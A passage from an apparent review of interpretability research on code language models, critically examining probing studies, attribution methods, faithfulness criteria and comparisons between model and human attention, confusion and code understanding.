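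The experiment is good evidence against the objection that the probe worked out the robot's position itself instead of reading it from the model's hidden states. It doesn't show that the model uses the position to choose its next command, because Jin and Rinard changed what the probes had to predict without changing the hidden states.

### Reading whether code will be correct

Two studies from 2026 show how hard it can be to tell what information a successful probe is using. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. A linear probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The probe's AUC was 0.881.

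Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, so the probe may have relied partly on length. Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, then subtracted the predictions. The probe still reached an AUC of 0.842, so length explains only a small part of the result.

But the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same for every attempt the model might make at a task, so the probe can only identify tasks that this model tends to solve, not which attempts are good. Detecting a task's difficulty might be enough for that. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and subtracting the effect of length doesn't remove difficulty. One test would be to check whether other models' success on the same tasks predicts this model's success as well as the probe does. If so, the probe may be detecting something about the problem and very little about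 this model's solution.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared different solutions to the same task, so a method can't score well by detecting task difficulty. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best method subtracted the average hidden state for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones, then scored new programs by how far their hidden states pointed in the resulting direction. The test was to pick the one correct program out of four, where guessing gives 25%.

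Average accuracy was 56.7% on BigCodeBench and 52.8% on HumanEval when the direction came from other tasks in the same benchmark. The best set-up for one benchmark was often poor for the other. With one type of prompt, averaging the hidden states over the whole program gave 71–77% on BigCodeBench, while reading only the last token gave 48–54%. On HumanEval, reading only the last token was better, at 65–75% compared with 50–64% for averaging.

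The direction could also partly reflect style, because the correct program in each training pair was the benchmark's reference solution and the incorrect one was a model's failed attempt. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore created pairs that differed by a single fault, such as `!=` in place of `==`. On BigCodeBench, directions from these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy. But when used to choose the correct program out of four, they were right only 19.6% of the time, below chance. Choosing the layer using the benchmark itself raised this to 32.9%. On HumanEval the loss was much smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

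A probe can be very good at detecting small faults but useless for judging independently written solutions, yet either result could be reported as evidence that the model represents "correctness". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that what a probe's direction captures depends on the programs used to find it as well as on the model.

### Changing the hidden state

To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and correctly predict how the output will change. Suppose a model must predict what `count_above` returns for `[3, 8, 5, 9]` and a limit of 4, and a probe reads from its hidden states that `total` is 1 after the second item. A researcher alters the states so that the probe reads 2, then lets the model continue. If the model uses this value, its answer should change from 3 to 4, but its answer to a question about `limit` should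 stay the same. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. Jin and Rinard describe a successful experiment of this kind on a model trained on transcripts of Othello games. After researchers edited the model's representation of the board, its next moves were consistent with the edited board.

A simpler test removes the information. If a linear probe reads a property along the direction $w$, the edit is

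$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which leaves nothing along $w$ for the probe to read. With $w = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 2)$, the new state is $(0, 2)$. If the output doesn't change, the model probably didn't depend on that direction, although it may hold the same information elsewhere. If the output falls apart, the edit may have removed something more basic, as seems to have happened with Tahimic and Cheng's "correctness" direction.

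Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared the layer at which a probe can read an answer from the model's hidden state with the layer at which the model itself can decode it. They used short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. At each layer, they used a linear probe to predict the correct answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They also copied this state into a second run of the same model, where the prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

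In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first succeeded an average of 10.7 layers before both methods succeeded at the same layer, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth. The definition somewhat inflates the gap, because the probe must also succeed at the later layer, so the gap can never be negative. The second run is also harder than normal operation because later layers can no longer draw on the code. Even so, a probe's success at one layer is poor evidence that the model could produce the answer from that state.

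Chen and colleagues then altered the model's normal runs. In some failed runs, the probe had found the correct answer but the model never reached a state it could decode. Inserting the state from the layer where the probe first succeeded into the last few layers produced the correct answer in 22–38% of these runs, depending on the type of program, compared with about 11% expected from replacing the wrong digit with another at random. Of the runs that were already correct, 84–100% stayed correct after the same treatment. So the early states sometimes contained information that could produce the right answer, but the model had failed to use it.

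A more specific experiment compared loops with the same steps written out line by line, a form the model handled less well. Chen and colleagues ran the model on the written-out version but replaced the output of the feed-forward networks in two late layers with their output from the run on the loop. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the model's score for the correct answer and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Using their output from a run on an unrelated program instead closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected none.

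These experiments test whether the model uses information about the answer, not about the program properties that most probes look for. Copying a whole hidden state or a component's output also copies everything else it contains, so it can't show that the model relied on the particular direction the probe found. The programs were short, and each answer was one digit.

Other interventions on code models are broader. For example, Yin and colleagues' experiments on language-specific neurons show that those neurons matter but not what information they carry. The probing results on syntax trees and data flow from 2021 to 2024 come from reading hidden states without changing them. A direct test would change the states so that the probe links the `total` on line 6 to line 2 instead of line 5, and check whether the model then predicts that `count_above` returns 0.

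## Whether different measures give the same answer

Altering hidden states tests one claim about one model. It takes less work to apply several accepted measures to the same models or explanations and compare the rankings. If two measures rank two models in opposite orders, at most one of them can be tracking a single property called interpretability. The usual reply is that interpretability covers several properties and the measures capture different ones, so researchers should report them side by side and expect them to differ.

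The reply is convincing for measures with different aims, since nobody would expect a probe's selectivity to match programmers' ratings of a diagram, but less so when two measures are meant to capture the same property.

### Twelve ways to compute what a model attends to

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, studied whether six models that write Python from English descriptions rely on the words that programmers consider important. Two of the researchers marked the essential words in 1,138 task descriptions from two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. On average they marked 7 words out of about 30.

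After the first 20 descriptions, the two labellers decided together to look for four kinds of words: data types, operations, conditions and properties such as "first" or "all". The marks therefore reflect this shared rule as well as each labeller's own judgement. The two labellers' agreement on the remaining descriptions was 0.72 for HumanEval and 0.73 for MBPP, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third researcher independently marked the 164 HumanEval descriptions, but not the other 974, and agreement among the three was 0.64.

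For the models, "attention" here means any score of how much each word mattered, and the researchers computed it in twelve ways. Six methods add up attention weights from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model reads the description or while it writes the code. Four use gradients (saliency or input times gradient, again while reading or writing). The last two alter the description and measure how the output changes. SHAP deletes words, while BERT masking replaces one word at a time with a likely substitute and measures how much the text of the regenerated program differs from the original output.

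### Top-K overlap and Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose the description is "Count the items in a list that exceed a limit", and the programmers mark "Count", "items", "exceed" and "limit". A method gives its five highest scores to "Count", "items", "list", "limit" and one of the two "a"s.

Top-K overlap compares the words the programmers marked with the model's K highest-scoring words, here with K = 5. Three of the model's five words are among the four the programmers marked, so precision is 60%, recall is 75%, and the F1 score is 0.67.

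Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the share of words on which the two sides differ, and $D_e$ is the share on which they would differ by chance. In the example they differ on "exceed", "list" and "a", so $D_o$ is 3/10. The two sides gave 20 labels in total, 9 "important" and 11 "not important". Two labels drawn at random from the 20 differ with probability 0.52, so alpha is 1 − 0.3/0.52, or about 0.42. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

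Because the model must pick exactly K words, its score usually can't reach 1. If programmers mark 7 words out of 30, a model that ranks those 7 highest scores only 0.80 with K = 5 and 0.76 with K = 10.

### How far the method decides the score

The table gives alpha for CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters that did best of the five open models at writing correct code.

| Method | Top 5 words | Top 10 words |
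|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Input times gradient, while writing | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| SHAP | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Attention in the last layer, while writing | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention in all layers, while writing | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attention in the first layer, while writing | −0.17 | 0.04 |

Every row uses the same model, tasks and programmers' marks. For the top 5 words, CodeGen's agreement with programmers is either modest or below chance, depending on the method.

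The order of the models changes too. With BERT masking and the top 10 words, GPT-4 has the lowest alpha of the six models, at 0.17, while the others score between 0.25 and 0.28. With SHAP it has the highest, at 0.20, but the others are so close (0.17 to 0.19) that the difference means little. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed a way of reasoning unlike that of programmers. If so, GPT-4 would be expected to score lower than the others with SHAP as well, but it doesn't. GPT-4's low score could also come from how BERT masking works. A strong model can write the same solution in many ways, so replacing an unimportant word might change the program's text but not what it does, and BERT masking would then overstate that word's importance.

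Even among measures that use only attention weights, the choice of layer can also change how the models rank. With the top 5 words and weights recorded during reading, PolyCoder ranks first of the five open models in agreement with programmers when the weights come from the first layer (0.19), but fourth when they come from the last (−0.03).

The ranking of methods also depends on whether they are scored by F1 or alpha. Averaged over the five open models, BERT masking with the top 20 words has the highest F1 of the twelve methods (52.1%) but the lowest alpha (0.12). With the top 10 words, it again leads on F1, but input times gradient leads on alpha by 0.31 to 0.26. The paper's text says BERT masking leads on both scores with the top 10 words, but its table contradicts this.

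SHAP's low scores may be partly noise. If a ranking is informative, precision should fall as K grows, because the best words come first. For CodeGen, precision with BERT masking falls from 52% to 42% to 37% as K goes from 5 to 10 to 20. With SHAP it stays at 33%, which is roughly what a random ranking would give. SHAP's alpha is above zero, so the ranking may not be entirely random. But the researchers computed the ranking from only 50 altered versions of each description, which is few for 30 words.

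Under all twelve methods, no model agrees with the programmers nearly as much as the programmers agree with each other. The highest alpha with the top 5 or 10 words is 0.48, for CodeParrot, which solved the fewest tasks. These models and these programmers therefore seem to favour different words, though how much they differ, and which model is closest, depends on the method.

Kou and colleagues also used BERT masking to examine 211 wrong programs, and concluded that attention could explain 57 of the errors (27%). For GPT-4 it could explain only 3 of 39. In 25 of the 57 cases, the right word had a high score but the code didn't match its meaning. For example, CodeGen was asked for the nth Bell number and wrote a function for factorials. In the other 32 (15% of the 211), the model seemed to give an important word too little attention. The analysis didn't include correct programs, so it can't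 show whether this is less common when the code is right.

### The method people preferred

In a separate study, 22 students averaging more than five years of programming experience read eight task descriptions and the code CodeGen generated from them. For each task, they saw three versions of the description, one highlighting the top 10 words by SHAP, one by input times gradient and one by attention weights. They rated each version from 1 to 7.

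Participants rated SHAP highest on all three questions. Its highlighting scored 5.13 for matching their own attention, compared with 4.59 for input times gradient and 3.62 for attention weights. They also thought SHAP explained the model's success or failure better and were keener to see it used in real work, though its lead over input times gradient on that last question was only borderline significant. Still, 14 of the 22 participants said they lacked trust in the model after seeing the explanations.

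The paper doesn't compare these ratings with how well each method agreed with programmers' marks, but its tables include the figures needed to do so. For CodeGen and the top 10 words, alpha is 0.17 for SHAP and 0.31 for input times gradient, so participants preferred the method that agreed less with the marks. SHAP has the lowest agreement of the three if the third version used attention from the last layer (alpha 0.25), according to the methods section, but not if it used attention from all layers (0.15), according to the results section.

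The first question and alpha both concern agreement with programmers' attention, so this conflict is hard to explain by a difference in aims. It may instead arise because the eight descriptions are unrepresentative of the 1,138, or because two researchers following a shared rule mark different words from 22 students. The students had also read the generated code before they rated the highlighting, which could have changed which words seemed important.

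Kou and colleagues summarise their results by saying that methods which alter the input agree best with programmers and are also the ones programmers prefer. But the finding about agreement rests on BERT masking, which participants never saw, and the finding about preference rests on SHAP, which participants rated well even though it agreed poorly with programmers.

In *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4 and two open-weight models use bug reports when they repair code. They measured the models' attention to a report only by removing parts of it, partly because earlier studies had found that such methods match human reasoning well. Choosing a method for that reason builds some agreement with people into the result. A better reason is that removing text directly tests its effect on the output. On 100 reports, Qwen3-32B's repairs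 were more likely to succeed when the model relied on the parts developers had marked. Because the study used only this method, we can't tell whether that link would hold under gradients or attention weights.

### Fidelity and the truly vulnerable lines

For vulnerability detectors, researchers can compare an explanation with the actual flaw instead of with people's opinions. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested ten explanation approaches on seven detectors, all small networks of an older kind. They applied five approaches to the four detectors that read a program as a graph, and the other five to the three that read it as a sequence of tokens.

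Their first measure, fidelity, is the average fall in the detector's confidence after the researchers alter the k tokens that an explanation ranks highest. It is close to comprehensiveness. The second is line coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|E \cap V|}{|V|}$$

where $E$ is the set of tokens the explanation selects and $V$ is the set of tokens on the lines that experts or software have labelled as relevant to the flaw. These can be the lines that trigger the vulnerability or the lines that a fix would change. In one test program, the code reserves 50 characters for a variable and later copies 99 characters out of it, reading past its end. The copy on line 9 is the trigger, while the fix is to reserve more space on lines 3 to 5.

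The next table shows results for one detector, SySeVR, on artificial test programs, with seven tokens per explanation. DeepLift and LRP pass the output's score backwards through the network to the input. Coverage here means coverage of the lines that the fix changes.

| Method | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Input times gradient | 0.65 | 0.19 |
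| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Random tokens | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Highest possible coverage | – | 0.86 |

For one detector, LIME has twice DeepLift's fidelity but lower coverage. The two measures rank the methods more similarly for another detector, VulDeePecker, where DeepLift comes last on both. The differences in coverage are too small to support a firm ranking. More importantly, every method beats randomly chosen tokens easily on fidelity but only narrowly on coverage.

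Cheng and colleagues judged fidelity insufficient on its own because it varied greatly with the detector and the data, and because a high score didn't mean that an explanation pointed to the flaw. For the detector SySeVR, LIME's fidelity fell from 0.86 on artificial programs to 0.22 on real ones. GNNExplainer's explanations of another detector, IVDetect, had fidelity between 74% and 92%, but their coverage of the triggering lines ranged from 7% to 64%. A related score, computed by keeping only the selected parts of the program, was even less useful because random selections also scored well.

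They are right if the purpose is to lead a developer to the flaw. But low coverage isn't evidence of an unfaithful explanation. If a detector reacts to a variable's name, a faithful explanation will highlight the name and may have a coverage of zero. Cheng and colleagues found signs that the detectors rely on irrelevant features. After they repaired vulnerable programs by hand, the detectors still flagged a significant share of them, a larger share than of the repaired versions that came with the data. The detectors had apparently learned what the usual fixes look like. Coverage therefore depends on both the detector and the explanation, and either could be responsible for a low score.

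*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025), a later study, attributes the problem to the detectors. It measured the overlap between the lines that most influenced transformer-based detectors and the lines that were truly vulnerable. In one example, a CodeBERT detector correctly flagged a function, but the lines just before and after the vulnerable one drove its answer. The study concluded that harmless lines consistently bias these detectors. It computed influence in three ways, with attention weights, integrated gradients and a version of LRP, so a defect in any one method is a less likely explanation for the mismatch.

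### Different quantities or mistakes

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a conflict between two attribution methods is informative only if both explain the same output, represent missing input in the same way and use the same kinds of altered input. Gradient saliency and the usual version of SHAP don't meet these conditions, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. The paper cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between methods that people often treat as interchangeable was below 0.5.

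The two methods that ranked GPT-4 first and last don't meet the conditions either. SHAP deletes words and adds up the effects on each predicted token, while BERT masking substitutes words and compares whole programs. Both alphas could be right, but then how closely GPT-4's attention matches that of programmers depends on the method, and anyone who makes a claim about it has to name the method.

Some disagreement between methods is still error. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines whether attribution methods systematically favour certain words or positions, which would be a defect in the method rather than a different property of the model. Disagreement may also come from random noise, as with SHAP's 50 samples. Researchers could check for noise by running the same method twice with different samples. If the two runs disagree as much as two different methods do, researchers don't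 need to assume that the methods measure different things.

The tests used to evaluate explanation methods also conflict with one another. In Chanin's comparison of similar sparse autoencoders, for example, the metrics' rankings barely correlated. In another experiment outside code, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 sparse features with the effects of changing those features. The scores predicted to some extent which features mattered most (a correlation of 0.26), but not the direction of the effect (−0.05). A probe's weights predicted direction much better (0.41).

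### Three criteria that choose three different winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that common definitions of faithfulness can put the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Their example has an input with four parts. Rescaled so that the scores read as a model's confidence, it works as follows:

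| Parts the model receives | Confidence |
|---|---|
| All four | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 |

One explanation selects parts 2 and 3, and another selects parts 3 and 4. On sufficiency, where lower is better, the first does better, with a score of 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65 against 0.70 for the second. Comprehensiveness is computed by removing the selected parts, and higher is better. Removing parts 2 and 3 leaves 1 and 4, so the first explanation scores 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75. Removing parts 3 and 4 leaves 1 and 2, and the second explanation scores 0.95, so it does better on this measure.

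A third criterion, infidelity, measures how well the attribution scores predict the effect of changing the input. This example changes the input by removing one part at a time, which lowers the confidence by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for parts 1 to 4. An explanation with exactly those four scores has an infidelity of zero, the best possible. Yet its two highest-ranked parts, 1 and 2, are the worst of the three selections on both other criteria, with a sufficiency of 0.95 and a comprehensiveness of 0.70.

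The criteria conflict in this example because the parts interact, not because of measurement error, since every confidence is exact. Part 1 adds a lot to the other three parts together but little to part 2 alone. Code has many such interactions. For example, a copy may be dangerous only if an earlier line failed to check a length. The proof uses numbers chosen to produce reversals, so it shows that they are possible but not how often the criteria conflict on real code models.

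Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but a set of highlighted lines doesn't specify what it claims. It could mean that the output depends on those lines or that those lines are enough to produce it. They propose that anyone who reports a faithfulness score should state three choices and justify each from the explanation's purpose:

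- which altered inputs the test compares with the original
- what counts as a good response from the model to each alteration
- how the test combines the results into one number

Their main example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. If the notice is meant to help applicants find errors that matter, the Shapley ranking is a questionable choice, even though it divides responsibility consistently.

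The same reasoning applies to a vulnerability detector. A developer who wants to know which edit would clear a warning needs an explanation that does well on tests that remove or replace the highlighted code, and comprehensiveness is the closer test. An auditor who suspects that a harmless pattern can set off the detector needs to know which code is sufficient to trigger a warning. The framework covers only tests that change the input to a fixed model, so it leaves out tests such as Robin's, which retrain a network on the selected features.

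The proposal makes disagreement between measures easier to interpret, but it also gives researchers more freedom, because almost any criterion suits some purpose. A researcher could compute eight scores, pick the most favorable, and then find a purpose that fits it, while still technically following the proposal. Stating the purpose and the three choices before running the test would prevent this.

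## Whether resemblance to people shows understanding

Even if researchers agreed on one measure of a model's attention, and it matched programmers' attention closely, they would still disagree about what the match meant. Some take human-like focus as a sign that people can understand the model. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* tested whether large models learn to focus on code as people do, in the hope that developers could then describe the models' behaviour in human terms. Others hold that a model may do the task well in a different way. A compiler ignores the meaning of names, yet it translates `count_above` correctly. Similar focus doesn't guarantee understanding either, since a beginner may look at the comparison on line 4, where an expert would look, and misread it.

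"Understanding" in this debate can also mean either how well the model understands programs or how well people understand the model. Resemblance to people could be evidence of one and not the other. For example, a teacher could easily predict a model that made all the usual beginner's mistakes, but it would make them because it understood programs badly.

### Models that agree with each other but not with programmers

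In the eye-tracking study, 27 programmers each wrote summaries of 24 or 25 Java methods. For 68 methods, the researchers averaged how often and how long people looked at each token. They then used SHAP to estimate how much each token influenced the summaries written by five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, StarCoder, Code Llama, and a small transformer called NCS. They tested GPT-3.5 both with and without two human-written summaries to imitate.

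| Comparison | Methods with a significant correlation | Mean correlation in those methods |
|---|---|---|
| People and a model | At most 22% | −0.33 to 0.01 |
| Two models | 85% | 0.55 to 0.76 |

Of the correlations, 22% were significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But most of the significant correlations between people and models were close to either 0.5 or −0.5. On some methods, a model's focus resembled that of programmers, while on others the model tended to focus more on the parts that programmers focused on less.

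The paper suggests that the models may look different from people either because SHAP measures a model's focus poorly or because models reason about code differently. Random noise in SHAP can't fully explain the mismatch, because noisy rankings would not agree so well between models. But a shared bias could. If SHAP tends to favor certain kinds of tokens whatever the model, it would make the models look similar to each other and different from people.

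Compared with people, the models relied more on comments, return values, literals and assignments, and less on method calls and on names defined elsewhere. This may also be because SHAP measures influence on the output, while fixations measure something closer to effort. A comment often contains words that belong in the summary, so removing it would change the output a lot, even though a person can read it quickly. A person may look much longer at a call to a method whose body isn't shown, because they have to guess what it does. The two measures could therefore differ even if people and models drew on the same information.

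The study also doesn't compare programmers with one another. Its human baseline compares the number of fixations with their duration, which both measure the same gaze. Programmers agreed only modestly with one another in Su and McMillan's datasets, so it would be unreasonable to expect a model to score close to 1.

An expert then rated the models' summaries for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and readability. None of the four ratings was significantly related to how closely a model's focus matched programmers' focus (correlations from −0.13 to 0.13, all with p above 0.37). This seems to contradict Pradel and Paltenghi, who found closer agreement on methods that the models named well. However, the analysis left out every case in which the correlation between the model's focus and the programmers' was not significant. The reported p-values imply that only about 48 of the 408 combinations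 of model and method remained. With so few, a correlation would have to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study is good evidence against a strong link between human-like focus and summary quality, but not against a modest one.

### Code that surprises a model and unsettles a reader

Comparing how people and models behave, rather than where they focus, avoids having to choose an attribution method. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same code confuses both. They used "atoms of confusion", which are short, valid code patterns that programmers often misread. For example, `int R = 3 + V1++;` adds the old value of `V1` to 3 and then increases `V1`. The clean version has the same effect but puts `V1++` in a separate statement. In the counting function, `if not item <= limit` would be a confusing way to write line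 4.

For the model, they measured the perplexity of each token, which is the inverse of the probability the model gave it:

$$\text{perplexity}_i = \frac{1}{P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})}$$

A token to which the model assigned a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one assigned 0.002 has a perplexity of 500. The human data came from existing recordings of brain activity in 24 programmers working out what short Java programs do. An eye tracker showed when each person's eyes reached the confusing region, and electrodes measured the brain's response over the front of the head 400 to 800 milliseconds later. In ordinary reading, this response tends to follow a word that is unexpected but plausible.

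Across 72 pairs of programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's highest perplexity within the region was greater for the confusing version than for the clean one (effect size 0.45). Higher perplexity went with a stronger brain response among the confusing versions (rank correlation 0.47), but hardly at all among the clean ones (0.05). Abdelsalam and colleagues conclude that the same code confuses people and language models similarly.

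The result for clean code is a problem for this conclusion, since a general measure of confusion should also identify which clean programs are slightly harder, though clean regions may vary too little for this to show. When the researchers used peaks in perplexity to choose the regions, the correlation was 0.31 in clean programs and 0.37 in confusing ones. This method found 46 of the 72 known confusing patterns. But it also marked 112 regions in the clean programs, almost as many as the 115 in the confusing ones, so a developer who relied on it would get many warnings about ordinary code. Some of those warnings may be right, because "clean" here means only less confusing than the alternative.

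A more basic difficulty is that perplexity depends on the probability a model assigns to code, and a model can assign a low probability to code that it understands. It might give `V1++` a very low probability in the middle of an expression and still compute the right value for `R`. People may react to such code because they have seldom read it, and models because it seldom appears in their training data. If so, the correlation is good evidence that people and models have similar expectations about code.

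A model's expectations can still be useful when they resemble people's. Abdelsalam and colleagues report that Casalnuovo and colleagues (2020) showed programmers equivalent versions of code that differed in perplexity. People were slower and less accurate on the versions with higher perplexity. A tool could therefore use a model's perplexity to find code that readers may find difficult, even if no one has shown that the model reads code as they do.

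### Failing on the same programs

Getting an answer wrong is closer to what most people mean by not understanding. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier study. The task was to predict the exact output of a short Python or JavaScript function for a given input. Each of the 20 functions had five versions: the original, one with uninformative names, one with misleading names, one with scrambled control flow, and one with both uninformative names and scrambled control flow.

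Software scrambles the control flow by cutting a function into pieces and putting them inside a loop that uses a state variable to decide which piece runs next. In `count_above`, the line `total = 0` might go under "if the state is 0" and the original loop under "if the state is 1". The function still returns 3 for the usual list, but readers can no longer see its order of execution from the layout of the code.

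The table shows how well each model's accuracy on the tasks correlated with that of the students, along with average accuracy on three of the five versions.

| | Type | Correlation with students | Original code | Misleading names | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | Reasoning | 0.47 | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Reasoning | 0.37 | 64% | 52% | 56% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Reasoning | 0.36 | 45% | 34% | 33% |
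| Qwen3 0.6B | Reasoning | 0.30 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Code | 0.10 | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 0.08 | 16% | 12% | 20% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Code | 0.02 | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| Students | – | – | 40% | 38% | 31% |

Reasoning models, which companies train to write out intermediate steps before they answer, tended to fail where students failed, but the other three models did not. Le and colleagues suggest that developers should treat this resemblance as an advantage, because the model's failures would be easier to inspect and supervise.

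The most human-like model in the table got almost everything wrong. So a high correlation doesn't show that a model understands programs, and Le and colleagues accept this. The experiment didn't test the separate claim that a high correlation makes a model easier to supervise, since nobody in the study supervised a model or predicted its answers.

Doing worse on the same tasks is also weak evidence that people and models reason alike, because some tasks are harder by almost any method. Suppose someone traces `count_above` by hand and slips on 1% of the items. They would get the right answer 96% of the time with four items and 67% with 40. A model that writes out the same steps and slips as often would show the same pattern, even if its slips had different causes. This could explain why only the reasoning models resembled students. Some answers are also easier for both people and models to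 guess, such as the output of a function that returns true or false.

How difficult a model finds a task also depends on the prompt. With a plain request, Phi-4 Mini got every task wrong. When the prompt asked for a line-by-line simulation and included a worked example, it got between 15% and 65% right, depending on the version. The correlations use averages over 21 kinds of prompt, some of which limited the answer to very few tokens, so they describe a mixture of conditions that no developer would use.

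People and models differed most clearly on code with misleading names. The most experienced students did better on it than on the original code (56% against 40%), while the two strongest models did 11 or 12 points worse. Le and colleagues infer that experts rely on structure instead of names. But the percentages match 15 correct answers out of 27 and 17 out of 42, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. The "experts" were also undergraduates who had reported more experience than the others.

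The two studies disagree about DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Abdelsalam and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other models, including this one, and report very similar results. In the study by Le and colleagues, an instruction-tuned version of it had almost no correlation with students. If both results hold, roughly the same code that confuses programmers is hard for the model to predict, but the model doesn't tend to fail on the code that students fail on. "Human-like" would then describe a particular behaviour, since a model could resemble people in one way and not the other.

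### Which programs count as understood

*On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models understand the same programs that people do. Its human data came from a study by Scalabrino and colleagues, in which 63 students and professional developers made 444 assessments of Java code and answered questions about it. A program counts as understood if the answers were at least half right.

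They tried four measures of whether a model understood a program. In the first, the models answered the same questions as the people. In the second, each model wrote 50 summaries of a program, and the program counted as understood if the summaries were similar to one another, on the assumption that a model that didn't understand the code would describe it differently each time. A model can also be consistently wrong, so the third measure compared the summaries with one written by a stronger model, and in the fourth a stronger model judged them.

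Agreement with people looks fairly good. F1 scores ranged from 66% to 72% across nine models on the second measure, and seven of the nine scored between 72% and 73% on the third. Rong and colleagues call this partial to moderate alignment.

But models whose results carried no information about which programs people understood would be expected to get similar scores. The paper describes 82% of the programs as understandable, but the reported scores imply that the figure in the test was 57%. Calling every program understandable would then give an F1 of 72.6%, with precision of 57% and recall of 100%. On the third measure, five of the nine models did this, and the best of the others scored 72.7%. The method makes this outcome likely because it sets the similarity cut-off so that about 90% of programs pass.

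AUC is a better guide because labelling everything understandable doesn't raise it. It was close to chance (0.5) for nearly every model and measure, which Rong and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to the mixture of readers.

They argue that the models agree most with professional developers, and their F1 scores do rise with experience:

| Readers | F1 of seven models on the third measure | Share of programs these readers understood, if the models called all of them understandable |
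|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 59.2% | 42% |
| Master's students | 65.4% | 49% |
| PhD students | 76.9% | 62% |
| Professionals | 86.4% | 76% |

Seven of the nine models have identical scores in every row, which suggests that they labeled all the code understandable for every group. That answer is right most often for the group that understands the most. F1 would then rise from students to professionals only because professionals understand more code.

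The AUC figures give the claim some independent support. For professionals, the third measure reached 0.71 with one model and between 0.59 and 0.68 with the others, while for undergraduates and master's students it stayed near 0.5. However, these are the highest values over a range of cut-offs, chosen separately for each model, and the best of many noisy results will usually be above 0.5. The separation may be real, but it needs to be tested on new programs with the cut-offs fixed beforehand.

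The result is also in some tension with that of Le and colleagues, whose reasoning models resembled undergraduates at all three levels of experience about equally. The two results could both be right, because the studies used different tasks and Le and colleagues included no professionals. Neither supports the general claim that models understand code as experts do.

### Predicting brain activity from a model's states

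Brain imaging could let researchers compare models with people's brain activity as well as their behaviour. Karas, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing*, used scans of 23 computer science students who typed answers on a special keyboard inside the scanner. Nine questions asked for simple C++ code, such as a function that tests whether a number is positive. Nine others asked for opinions in English, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many.

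The scanner recorded activity throughout the brain every 0.8 seconds. For each of these moments, the researchers gave a language model the question, the participant's answer so far and the keys they were pressing, then took the vector for the last token at one of the model's layers. (Srikant and colleagues, in a related study from 2022, averaged instead of taking one token.) They then learned to predict the signal in each voxel, a cube of brain 2.4 mm wide, by choosing the weights $w$ that minimise

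$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y$ is the recorded signal over time and each row of $X$ holds the model's vectors for that moment and several earlier ones, because blood flow responds to brain activity with a delay. The second term penalises large weights, which keeps the prediction from fitting noise. This is much like a linear probe, except that the thing to predict is in a person's head instead of in the program. The researchers fitted the weights on 90% of each scan and correlated the predicted and recorded signals on the rest.

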